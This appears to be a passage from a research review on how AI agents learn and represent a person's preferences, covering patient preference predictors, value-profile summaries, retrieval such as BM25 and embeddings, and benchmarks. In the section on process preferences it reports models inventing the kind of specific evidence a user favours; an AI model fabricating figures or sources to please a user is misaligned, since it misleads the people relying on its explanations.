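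Language models may also be worse at learning from choices that involve moral judgements. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could predict individuals' decisions about who should receive a transplant. Adding 20 of a person's earlier decisions to the prompt produced little or no systematic improvement. Those decisions were informative, since a small neural network fitted to the same 20 predicted 82% of the person's other decisions, and 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. With lotteries, by contrast, Claude did about as well as a fitted model.

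More choices may also be necessary when each option has several features. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 examples of treatment choices by synthetic patients. Its accuracy was 53% after five examples and 64% after ten, and then levelled off. It predicted best when the two treatments were clearly different, which is when a prediction is least needed. GPT-4 is an old model, and the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* date from mid-2025 at the latest, so current ones may do better on both tasks. Until someone repeats these tests with current models, a builder who puts a list of moral choices into a prompt should check that the list improves the model's predictions.

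### Medical dilemmas

Medical decisions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves are a better test of values, and the stakes are much higher. Usually a relative or friend acts as surrogate, and the standard of substituted judgment requires the surrogate to decide as the patient would have. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, surrogates often misjudge what the patient would want and find the task very stressful. Some researchers have therefore proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, an AI system that would predict a particular patient's preferences.

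P4-DT, a 2026 version, learns from a patient's answers to varied medical dilemmas. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the general approach. The system estimates how a person weighs priorities such as living longer, comfort, independence and not burdening others, and how these weights shift between situations, then applies them to a new scenario. Varying the dilemmas matters for the same reason that easy lotteries were uninformative. A patient who always chooses comfort over a few more weeks of life may choose differently if the extra time would let her see a grandchild born.

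An agent can learn from such answers through its prompt alone. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which also concerns planning for future medical care, describes software that put a person's answers to earlier scenarios into later prompts.

In a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, P4-DT matched the patients' choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates without its help. This difference is far larger than any in the lottery experiment, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

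One is the small sample. If the agent's lead had a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead would be about 11 to 43 points. For comparison, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies of surrogates that covered 2,595 pairs, or about 160 per study.

The surrogates also did unusually badly. Across the studies tabulated in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71%, and three-quarters of the results were 64% or higher. P4-DT would lead a typical surrogate by about 11 points, less than half its original lead. This is only a rough adjustment because the scenarios differ between studies.

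Finally, the agent had the patient's answers to the dilemmas, while the surrogates relied on what they already knew. A surrogate who read the same answers might predict much better. In one study in the dementia review, surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher, and in another, accuracy was higher when the surrogate and patient had already talked about her preferences. Both results suggest that stated values help people predict someone's choices. P4-DT's lead over surrogates doesn't show whether the dilemmas helped more than a written statement of the patient's values would have.

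The dilemmas are also hypothetical, whereas the lotteries paid real money. An economist would class the answers as stated preferences, although they take the form of choices. Nobody can check what a patient says she would do about a ventilator against what she would want once she is incapacitated. The studies of surrogates have the same limitation.

Some ethicists would rather help patients write their own instructions than predict their preferences. Funer and Hempeler (2026) accept that predictors could be useful when a patient has left no guidance, but worry that enthusiasm for them will distract from advance directives, in which people set out the treatment they want in future. They call for more investment in digital tools that help people complete these directives. Marchegiani (2026) objects that personalised predictors, as usually proposed, are either unnecessary or unhelpful. This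 objection has some merit when the predictor relies on a patient's general digital history. If that history already contains her view on ventilation, the predictor is unnecessary, and if it consists of shopping and holiday emails, it may reveal little about ventilation. Asking her to work through dilemmas avoids the problem of irrelevant records, because her answers concern the decisions that matter.

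It also reveals conflicts while the patient can still resolve them. Suppose her directive refuses ventilation outright, but in the dilemmas she accepts it for two weeks when recovery is likely. She may have written the directive with permanent dependence in mind, or she may not have thought hard about the dilemma. NUS Medicine says its system points out such inconsistencies and shows which values lie behind each recommendation, so that patients can correct the directive or their answers.

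## How much of a person is lost when their record is summarised?

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude condensed 13 lottery choices into written instructions and lost almost nothing. A record of someone's votes, survey answers and emails is longer and more varied, so a summary has to leave most of it out.

### Why summarise at all?

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 US adults for about two and a half hours each and published their answers to 500 questions. In the sample of records that Hugging Face displays, one person's questions and answers run to about 130,000 characters, and a summary runs to between 11,600 and 18,500. Current models can read the full record, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put about 128,000 characters into each digital twin's prompt. But an agent that rereads the full record for each of forty ballot items processes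 about 5.2 million characters, compared with about 600,000 for a summary. Model providers generally charge by the amount of text, although many discount text that repeats across prompts.

A summary is also easier for the person it describes to check. The full record is about 20,000 words, much of it answer options she didn't choose. She could read the summary in ten minutes and correct it.

Irrelevant material may also distract the model. The Twin-2K-500 survey asks people whether their hands have been trembling and whether they would buy a box of juice pouches at a given price. An agent predicting the juice decision has no obvious use for the answer about trembling hands, but a prompt with the full record includes it.

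### How a summary goes wrong

Suppose the shareholder's record consists of four votes, three of them with comments.

| Proposal | Vote | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two supermarket chains | Against | "They'll close half the stores." |
| Sell a bankrupt airline to a rival | For | "The buyer is keeping the crews." |
| Report emissions at an oil company | For | "Investors need these numbers." |
| Report emissions at a steelmaker | For | (none) |

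A model might summarise this as "She opposes takeovers because they cost jobs. She believes companies should be open with the public and supports requests for disclosure."

The first sentence leaves out the airline. If the next ballot includes the sale of a failing retailer to a buyer who promises to keep the staff, an agent with this summary will probably vote against the sale, even though the full record contains a close precedent for voting in favour.

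The second sentence adds something she never said. It turns two votes on emissions into a belief about disclosure in general, and her concern for investors into a concern for the public. If she can vote on whether a bank should report its political donations, the agent will vote yes and confidently give a reason. She might agree, as the Stanford student did when Claude described a principle he had never stated. Or she might want emissions figures only because they affect the value of her shares.

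Someone reading her own summary is more likely to notice a false sentence than an omission. She would probably object to "open with the public" if it was wrong, but she might approve "opposes takeovers" without remembering her vote on an airline takeover three years ago.

### How much of the useful information do value profiles keep?

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss on six datasets of ratings, such as judgements of whether a chatbot's reply was toxic and answers to political survey questions. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of values that would explain them. One profile for the toxicity data includes the phrase "Narrow definition of toxicity". Another model, the decoder, uses the profile to estimate the probability of each rating the person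 might give a new item.

The encoder only follows a prompt, but the researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it learned how to use profiles in general before it saw those of the people in the test. They trained other decoders in the same way but, instead of a profile, gave them the person's original ratings, her demographics or no information about her. The decoder with no information still learned how people typically rate each kind of item, which makes it a demanding baseline.

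The loss on one rating is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a representation R is the amount by which it reduces the average loss on held-out ratings:

I(R) = average loss with no information − average loss with R.

The share a profile preserves is I(profile) / I(original ratings).

Suppose the shareholder votes yes on a new item. With no information, the decoder gave yes a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 1 bit. With her past votes it gave 0.70, for a loss of 0.51 bits, and with her profile 0.64, for a loss of 0.64 bits. The past votes provided 0.49 bits of usable information and the profile 0.36, so the profile preserved 73%. The agent would vote yes either way. Losing a quarter of the information mostly makes the agent less sure, which can change its vote on close items or make it ask her more often,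 but it doesn't mean a quarter of its votes will be wrong.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the usable information on each of the four large datasets. Only three of these results are about people, because the fourth dataset treats abstract values, rights and duties as the raters. The quality of the model writing the profiles also mattered. On the toxicity data, profiles from two smaller models gave no significant improvement over knowing nothing about the person.

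Profiles also contained more usable information than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was the political survey, where party and ideology already predict many answers. Combining a profile with demographics generally worked best, so a builder who replaces someone's age, region and party with a description of her values may lose some of that information.

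A profile can preserve most of the usable information without containing much that is specific to one person. Sorensen and colleagues also assigned each rater to one of a few shared profiles. Two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information on the toxicity data and 51% on the political survey, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. In those two cases, a personal profile looks rather like one of the ready-made policies in pass-through voting. Shared profiles did noticeably worse than individual ones on hate speech, so how much a personal summary adds depends on the kind of decision.

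Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may invent generalisations. Several sets of values can fit the same ratings, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles or create them through an interview. Their accuracy tests don't measure how often the encoder gets a person's values wrong, because a profile can contain the wrong reason for a person's ratings and still predict them correctly.

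### The first summaries on Twin-2K-500

Each dataset in that study contained mostly one kind of rating. Twin-2K-500 is closer to a general record of a person, with questions on personality, reasoning, money, politics and spending. Toubia and colleagues held out 88 questions in 17 tasks. Sixteen tasks are classic experiments on biases in judgement, and the last asks whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Participants answered all of these again at least two weeks later, which gives a measure of how consistent their answers are.

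The scores are higher than match rates would be because numerical answers earn partial credit. A prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83%. Random guessing scores 59.2%, and when people answer the same questions twice, their second answers score 81.7% against their first.

GPT-4.1 mini scored 71.7% with the full text of a person's other answers. With the summary it scored 68.0% in the original preprint and 70.1% in the version published in a marketing journal, *Database Report* (2025). The summary therefore scored 3.7 points below the full text in the preprint and 1.6 points below it in the published version. The size of the loss is uncertain because the summary's score changed by 2.1 points between versions, which is more than the remaining gap.

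Another result suggests that a summary can lower the score even when no answers are missing. The model scored 70.5% when it received the complete answers in a structured data format, but 67.9% when the summary was added to them. The summary probably drew the model away from better evidence in the answers. Similarly, in the lottery experiment, Claude followed people's written instructions over their choices.

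The published summary kept 87% of the transcript's advantage over random guessing (11.0 of 12.6 points), but random guessing is a weak baseline. In a later test with 20 participants and a newer model, a prompt with no personal information scored about 69% on the 16 judgement tasks. If GPT-4.1 mini would also score close to that without personal information, the transcript added only about three points, and the summary lost more than half of them.

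### Choosing evidence for one kind of decision

That later test is part of Deng, Ye and Candogan's *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). Their main experiment replaced the general summary with a persona for a single task, the 40 purchase decisions. They developed the method on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products, for 600 decisions in each of the two surveys.

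A language model first read the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposed six traits that might matter. For each trait, the software picked out the relevant survey answers from each person and checked whether adding them improved predictions for the development group. Only spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands passed, and together they used seven survey answers. The software also compared rules for combining the traits and chose one that applies each trait separately, depending on the product.

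For example, one participant strongly avoided mainstream brands but gave mixed answers about her spending. The test product was a packet of Great Value chicken wings at $12.98. The rule treated the brand as mainstream and ignored her spending answers because they were mixed, so the agent correctly predicted that she wouldn't buy the wings. The same model with her full transcript predicted that she would.

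The model throughout was gpt-5.4-nano, a small and cheap one. These are its match rates with different information, alongside people's retest agreement.

| Information in the prompt | First survey | Repeat survey |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.573 | 0.558 |
| Task-specific persona and rule | 0.623 | 0.626 |
| Persona built without reading the purchase questions | 0.588 | 0.589 |
| Persona using traits that had failed the check | 0.571 | 0.558 |
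| Persona with both of these changes | 0.541 | 0.544 |
| Retest agreement | 0.850 | 0.850 |

Replacing the transcript with the persona raised the match rate by 5.0 points in one survey (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8.6) and 6.8 points in the other (roughly 3.6 to 10.1). These gains closed about a fifth of the gap between the transcript's match rate and the person's own consistency.

The other personas show that the gain came from selecting the right evidence. One built on traits that had failed the check was just as compact as the successful persona but did no better than the transcript. Reading the purchase questions before writing the persona also helped, by three to four points. That could be a problem for a shareholder's agent, because whoever writes her summary in January may not know what will be on the ballot in May.

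A better model may also need less help with selection. With the full transcript, the larger gpt-5.4 scored 0.605 and 0.608, about two points below the small model with its persona, a difference well within the margin of error.

A further check raises doubts about how personal the improvement is. Deng and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on the development group's purchases, using the seven survey answers and 14 facts about each product. It matched 65.8% of the repeat-survey answers, more than the language model did. When they gave it another person's survey answers, its predictions didn't change. The tree had learned which products people buy at which prices, but nothing about how people differ. A tree that used scores for the two traits reached 68.5%, and fell about three points, to 65.2%, when the scores belonged to someone else.

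The trees learned directly from human answers, so the comparison with the language model isn't entirely fair. But the persona prompt also includes general advice, such as treating price sensitivity as dependent on how necessary the product is, so some of its five to seven points may come from that advice rather than from the seven answers. Giving the language model other people's answers would settle this, but the study reports no such test.

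The approach also failed outside shopping. On the judgement tasks, none of nine similar traits improved significantly on a prompt with no personal information.

### Does a three-part profile help?

The same three researchers, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), also tested a more general way to organise the record in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. They divided each person's profile into background (who she is and what she knows), decision procedure (how she approaches choices) and evaluation (what she values, including her budget, her attitude to risk and what she would pay for things). For 100 people, this profile beat the full transcript by 1.27 points on gpt-5.4-nano and 1.19 points on gpt-5.4-mini. Each gain amounts to about one and a half more correct answers per person, out of 120 scored.

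Several comparisons help to explain the gain:

- A free-form profile of the same length, written by the same model from the same transcript, did 1.05 points worse than the three-part profile on nano. On mini it did 0.57 points worse, which was not statistically significant.
- Removing the section headings made no detectable difference.
- Adding the evaluation part to the other two improved accuracy by 1.44 points on nano and 1.22 on mini. Adding the decision procedure to the other two gave no significant gain.
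- Letting the model infer more about the person gave no significant gain either.

The free-form profile did slightly better than the transcript, by about 0.2 points on nano and 0.6 on mini (calculated by subtraction). Shortening alone therefore seems not to have lowered the score here, unlike with the original Twin-2K-500 summary. Ye and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had also found little loss from summarising interviews.

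The useful part was the content about what people value, but it improved predictions almost entirely for purchase decisions. This isn't surprising, because it covers budgets and willingness to pay. Purchase decisions were only one of the 17 tasks but made up a third of the scored answers. When the researchers gave each task equal weight, only mini's advantage over the transcript remained significant. The study also didn't compare the evaluation part with an equal amount of other relevant material, so the gain may come more from the extra information than from its category.

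The most cautious version of the profile used only what the person had stated. The boldest instructed the model to "infer aggressively" from demographics, patterns across questions and signs that her answers were unreliable, but its predictions were not detectably better. Invented generalisations are one of the main risks of a summary, so with no measurable gain from inference, someone writing a preference document has good reason to keep to what the person said.

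### Summaries of how someone wants work done

An agent often has to explain its decisions as well as make them, and people have preferences about the explanations too. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) studied what they call process preferences, such as how much evidence someone expects and how an analysis should be organised. In one case, a user corrected an AI assistant for analysing a product by market share when he wanted to know who used it and how. Six weeks later, he asked about a different product without repeating the correction. The test was whether a model with access to the first conversation would apply the correction to the second.

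The benchmark has 66 such cases. Three models answered them with no history, with the full earlier conversation, or with a preference the model had distilled from that conversation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how well each answer followed the preference. A score of 0 meant the answer ignored or contradicted the preference, 1 meant it followed the preference superficially, and 2 meant the preference changed the substance of the answer.

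The average score was about 0.63 without history, 0.84 with the full conversation (a gain of 0.204) and 0.87 with the distilled preference (a gain of 0.244). The two gains did not differ reliably, and at these averages, responses still followed preferences only superficially. When the prompt included an instruction to apply the distilled preference only where relevant, much of the benefit disappeared, even though the preference was relevant in every case.

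Answers given with either kind of history also contained fabricated evidence more often, meaning specific claims or sources that the task materials did not support. The rate was 5.8% without history (23 of 396 answers), 10.1% with the full conversation (40) and 10.4% with the distilled preference (41). In the examples Yang and Liu examined, the models had invented the kind of specific evidence the user liked. The increase was largest for Qwen-Max, and GPT-4o showed no increase with distilled preferences. A shareholder who writes "give me figures, not generalities" could get an explanation of her vote that contains invented figures. Distilling the conversation didn't reduce this risk, probably because a good summary keeps the request for evidence.

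The 66 cases come from only two users, one of whom is also an author, and 52 of the cases come from a single user. The "full history" was one conversation that the researchers already knew to be relevant. The study therefore compares a short text with a longer relevant one, and provides little evidence about condensing years of mixed material. The scoring is also uncertain because the judge model agreed with human raters less well than the raters agreed with each other.

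### When a shorter record is enough

A summary can be as good as the full record when the decisions to be predicted are all of one known kind and someone has checked which parts of the record help predict them. For example, seven answers predicted purchases better than a 500-question transcript did, at least for a small model. The same may be true of routine shareholder votes, since director elections and pay packages come up every year and a shareholder could test a summary on her votes from last year.

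Summarising a record is riskier when a decision depends on an exception, and none of these studies tested that properly. Survey answers on a five-point scale contain few conditions such as "unless workers keep their jobs", so the summaries had few to lose. Losing one would also barely change an average score. A summary that got only the takeover wrong would lower the shareholder's score over forty items by 2.5 points, less than the purchase study's margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

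A builder can reduce this risk by copying conditions and exceptions into the summary word for word and condensing only the rest. The builder can also list the votes or comments behind each general statement. "Supports disclosure (two votes, both on emissions)" is only a few words longer than "supports disclosure", and it gives the shareholder and the agent reason to doubt that the statement applies to political donations.

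## When does retrieving past statements work better than a fixed document?

Retrieval keeps every vote and comment in its original words, which preserves exceptions such as the shareholder's vote for the airline takeover. But an exception affects a decision only if the software selects it, whereas the agent receives the whole fixed document for every decision.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval takes four steps:

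1. Divide the record into items, such as one vote with its comment and date.
2. Score each item against a search query, usually the text of the new proposal.
3. Insert the k items with the highest scores into the prompt, usually as examples of what the person decided before.
4. Ask the model to decide, with those items and the proposal in front of it.

The standard way to score by shared words is BM25, a formula from search engines. It adds up a weight for each word that an item shares with the proposal, and rarer words have higher weights. In a record of N items, the common version gives a word that appears in n of them the weight

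ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

If two of the 100 items in the shareholder's record mention "emissions" and 40 mention "board", then "emissions" has a weight of 3.7 and "board" has a weight of 0.9. The full formula also adjusts for repeated words and long items.

BM25 treats "merger" and "takeover" as unrelated, but embeddings can connect them. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors a and b. It equals a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

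Neither retrieval nor a fixed document is always better. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) compared BM25, embeddings and recency as ways to choose four of a user's past items for each prompt, on seven tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model. When the model predicted which tag a user would give a film, its accuracy was 35.9% with no items, 37.7% with the most recent ones, 38.7% with BM25 and 39.6% with embeddings. The most recent items weren't chosen for their connection to the film, so about half the gain from embeddings came from seeing any of the user's past tags.

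### A precedent it finds and a principle it misses

Suppose the shareholder's record includes these four votes, and the software retrieves two items for each proposal.

| Past proposal | Vote | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Report emissions at an oil company | For | "Investors need these numbers." |
| Re-elect the board chair of a bank | Against | "He missed half the meetings." |
| Approve the chief executive's pay at a retailer | For | "Fair for the results." |
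| Reappoint an auditor that also sells the company advice | Against | "Nobody should mark their own homework." |

A new proposal calls for a cement maker to report its emissions. Her earlier vote on the oil company proposal also contains the words "report" and "emissions", so BM25 ranks it first, and embeddings probably would too. The prompt then includes how she voted on nearly the same question and why, and the model votes in favour.

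The next proposal is "Require the board chair to be independent of the chief executive". At many companies one person holds both jobs and so oversees their own work. Her remark about homework applies here, but she made it about an auditor. The only word the auditor item shares with the proposal is "the", which search software usually ignores, so BM25 retrieves the votes on the bank's chair and the retailer's pay instead. Neither shows what she thinks about one person holding both jobs, so the agent falls back on the model's defaults. Embeddings might rank the auditor vote higher, but the other two are still closer in subject. A fixed document containing her remark would have put it in the prompt.

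A builder could reduce this problem by changing the query. Salemi and his co-authors searched with the text of the task. Instead, the model could first list the principles at stake, such as people overseeing their own work, and then search for those.

Another option is to change how the software scores items. Salemi and his co-authors also trained embedding models to give higher scores to items that improved the language model's answers, which lowered the average error on product ratings from 0.299 stars to between 0.286 and 0.290. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) scores past messages with a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Its largest gains over existing memory systems came in long conversations where people implied their preferences rather than stating them.

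### Similar wording and similar opinions

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe) distinguishes semantic similarity from preferential similarity. Two texts are semantically similar if they discuss the same thing in similar terms, and preferentially similar if someone who agrees with one would agree with the other.

In one example, a person argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this argument a similarity of 0.87 to a near-copy saying the same thing should be illegal because religion does have a place in politics, but only 0.82 to a differently worded argument for secular law, which the person would presumably support.

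Blair and his co-authors made 875 tests by having GPT-4o rewrite real people's opinions in two ways. One rewrite kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. Four embedding models ranked the rewrite with the same opinion closer to the original in 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of tests, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The same models did better on real statements from 11 sets of online deliberation data. Given two statements that a participant had rated differently, they identified the preferred one 58% to 65% of the time. The difference between a participant's similarity scores for two statements is the sum of two parts, one from opinions and one from topic and style. People who agree often use similar words, so the two parts usually have the same sign. In the rewritten statements they have opposite signs, and the part from topic and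 style is usually larger in magnitude.

Retrieval can work even when similarity scores don't distinguish agreement from opposition. If the shareholder once wrote that online gambling should be illegal, and a company she owns shares in proposes to open a betting site, the software should retrieve her statement even though it opposes the proposal. The language model can then read it and vote against the proposal. Confusing agreement with opposition is a more serious problem if the software treats a high similarity score as a sign that she would approve, or fills gaps in her record with statements from people who seem to agree with her.

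Further training on artificial examples of the same kind raised the best embedding model's accuracy from 48% to 80% on the rewritten statements, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on the real ones. When Blair and his co-authors also had participants' votes on the topic, a simple adjustment to the original embeddings raised accuracy on the real statements to 77.6%. They still advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

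### Comparing a document with retrieval on the same model

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*. They used one model with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, and changed only the text in its prompt. In one task, the model predicted which of 15 categories a user would choose for a news article. In the other, it predicted the one-to-five star rating a user gave a product they had reviewed. Each task had 200 users, typically with about 188 past items each.

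The PersonaLink method writes a document of about 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) with a summary of the user's preferences, a few examples and some rules, such as giving three stars to a product that has a defect but still works. It then tests the document on some of the user's past items, rewrites it to correct the errors, and keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. The later rewrites added nothing significant to the first version.

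Retrieval used BM25. The document's scores in this table are those after two passes.

| Information in the prompt | Approximate tokens | News accuracy | Average rating error (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 250 | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| The user's document | 250 | 0.745 | 0.455 |
| 1 retrieved item | 100 | 0.695 | 0.415 |
| 3 retrieved items | 300 | 0.760 | 0.290 |
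| 5 retrieved items | 500 | 0.765 | 0.285 |
| 10 retrieved items | 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.290 |
| 20 retrieved items | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.250 |
| The user's whole record | 18,800 | 0.715 | 0.280 |

On news categories, the document came close to retrieval, scoring 0.745 to 0.755 after one or two passes, compared with 0.760 to 0.765 for three to five retrieved items. The gap of one to four articles out of 200 is not statistically significant, but a sample this small would probably miss a true difference of less than about six percentage points, so the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

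Retrieval worked better than the document on ratings. Five retrieved reviews reduced the average error by 43% compared with no information, while the document reduced it by 9%. Even one retrieved review did better than the document, with less than half as much text.

Yoon and colleagues say that retrieval kept improving as they added items, which fairly describes news accuracy, but the rating error barely changed between three and ten items before falling at 20. On news, giving the model the whole record worked worse than retrieving three items, probably because irrelevant articles distracted the small model.

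Substituting another user's profile tests whether the document helped because it described the right person. On news, the other user's profile raised accuracy by two points, while the user's own document raised it by ten. On ratings, the other user's profile made predictions worse than they were with no information. The benefit therefore didn't come just from a longer prompt.

In this study, the combination of a document and retrieved items scored 0.765 on news, no better than five retrieved items alone. Its rating error was 0.335, worse than with three or five retrieved items alone. The document seems to have drawn the model away from better evidence, as the summary did when Toubia and colleagues added it to complete survey answers.

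### Why ratings need examples

To choose a news category, a model may need only a rule, such as "she files stories about arts funding under politics". To predict a rating, it also needs to know where the person draws the line between three stars and four.

Suppose two people write that a kettle "works well but is noisy", but one gives it four stars and the other three. A document might describe the second person as "slightly strict", but that doesn't tell the model whether she would take off a star for noise. Her past reviews are more useful. If she gave three stars to a fan that was "good but loud" and four to a lamp whose only fault was a short cord, those ratings show how much a fault like noise matters to her.

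Yoon and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they removed parts of the document. Removing the rules lowered news accuracy by 4.5 points, more than removing any other part. Removing the examples raised the rating error the most, by 0.035 stars. These differences are small for 200 users.

Some of retrieval's advantage may also come from showing the model how reviewers in general match star ratings to what they write. In the tests by Salemi and his co-authors, the larger model had an average rating error of 0.308 with no personal information and 0.298 with four reviews retrieved by BM25. The examples helped that model much less than they helped the model in Yoon and colleagues' study, though the comparison is rough because the users and test items differed. Yoon and colleagues could test this explanation by retrieving reviews written by other people. Their existing control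 used another person's profile, matched to the document in length, so it can't show how much of retrieval's gain came from personal information.

Most shareholder votes are yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to choosing a category, but a vote on pay can depend on an amount. An agent can't tell from "opposes excessive pay" how to vote on a $20 million package, whereas her past votes for a $12 million package and against a $30 million one at least narrow the range. The same is true of the price at which she would accept a takeover.

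### What retrieval added on survey questions

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested how well retrieval predicts people's later survey answers. They used the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They built a digital persona, also called a digital twin, from each person's answers before 2023 and had it predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. Each of their two tests covered 500 people.

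The simplest personas contained 34 background facts, such as age and income. Others added a profile of up to 1,500 words that GPT-5.4 had written from the person's earlier answers. The remaining two versions combined this profile with retrieved answers, one finding them by shared words and the other by embeddings. The study therefore measures what retrieval adds to a document but can't show whether retrieval could replace one.

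These match rates are for the panel's recurring core questions about subjects such as health, family, work and politics. The personas drew on people's answers to one-off surveys.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
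| With answers retrieved by shared words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| With answers retrieved by embeddings | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Adding retrieval to the profile raised match rates by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and the two search methods did about equally well. When Jia and colleagues reversed the task and predicted answers to one-off surveys from people's core answers, retrieval didn't help, changing match rates by between −0.8 and +0.1 points.

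This may be because the earlier answers weren't closely related to the new questions. One of the one-off surveys was about people's WhatsApp networks, and earlier answers about health or religion were probably not very relevant to it. But Jia and colleagues don't report whether retrieval helped more when it found a closely related answer.

Their method may also have understated what retrieval can do. The model answered up to 20 questions at a time, and the software retrieved one set of about as many past answers for the whole group. It ranked past answers by their total similarity to all the questions, so an answer that settled one question could be left out in favor of answers loosely related to many. A voting agent can avoid this by searching separately for each proposal.

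The personas were most reliable when a question had few possible answers, most people gave the same answer, and the person usually answered as others did. One persona scored about 0.75, on a measure that combines correct predictions across the possible answers, for the easiest fifth of questions and the fifth of people with the most common answers. Accuracy was similar across sexes, age groups and household types.

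These conditions are not very encouraging for someone who wants an agent to represent her in particular. Jia and colleagues also left out a baseline that always predicts the most common answer, because a researcher wouldn't know that answer before running the survey. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of a 53% match rate comes from knowledge of individuals.

### When the preference is far back in a conversation

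Many people will mention what they want to an assistant in passing, without creating a document or a searchable record. The statement then stays in the conversation as it moves on to other subjects.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows a preference from earlier in a conversation. A user states a preference, such as disliking jazz, and unrelated conversation follows. The user then makes a request where an ordinary answer would conflict with that preference, such as asking for recommendations for a trip to New Orleans. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, and each preference appears in one explicit and two implied forms.

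When ten unrelated exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens, separated an explicit preference from the question it applied to, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. A reminder to consider the user's preferences often helped a lot, raising Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on restaurant questions from 7% to 91%. But after 300 exchanges, that model scored only 5% even with the reminder. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored 98% with a reminder at both lengths.

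Retrieval worked best for most of the six models on which Zhao and colleagues tested every method. The software found the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and added them to the prompt, so the model didn't have to find the preference itself. For two of the six models, a simple reminder worked as well or better.

Fine-tuning did better still for Mistral 7B, the only model it was tried on. The model was trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest. The training conversations included at most ten unrelated exchanges, but the model's answers also improved in conversations with 70. Fine-tuning taught the model to follow whatever preferences a user states, and didn't store any one user's preferences in the weights.

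These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Researchers still use PrefEval, for example in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). Newer tests suggest that models still have trouble following preferences stated much earlier in a conversation. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), GPT-5 and other models followed preferences less well in longer conversations and when the preference appeared further back.

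Other recent results suggest that finding a preference is often easier than using it properly. All ten models in *BenchPreS* (2026) could recall every stored preference they were tested on, but they had trouble judging when to apply them. A fixed document makes this a particular risk because it shows the agent every preference each time. The agent might apply the shareholder's rule about political donations to a proposal about charitable ones. Retrieval leaves out most unrelated preferences, though it could still select this rule because the rule and the proposal both mention donations.

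Models also have trouble with preferences that people only imply. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), accuracy was 49% when a preference matched a common stereotype of the user, 33% when it went against one, and 17.5% when the model had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. Searching a person's emails could make that last task harder, because a message may contain her brother's opinion of a company as well as her own.

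Some evidence from current frontier models suggests that original statements work better than notes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 200 questions about preferences that had changed after an event in the user's life. With the relevant conversations in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When each model had only its own notes instead, the scores fell to 21.5% and 42%.

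## What does fine-tuning add, and what does it lose?

Unlike prompt documents and retrieval, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Researchers use the term for three kinds of training, but only one stores an individual's preferences in the weights.

A *personal adapter* is a small set of extra weights trained on one person's record. Training one on the shareholder's past votes lets her agent vote without any text about her in the prompt.

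A *group-trained model* learns from many people's decisions, each paired with a short description such as "woman, 58, conservative, no degree". It learns how people who fit a description tend to decide, and the prompt supplies the description.

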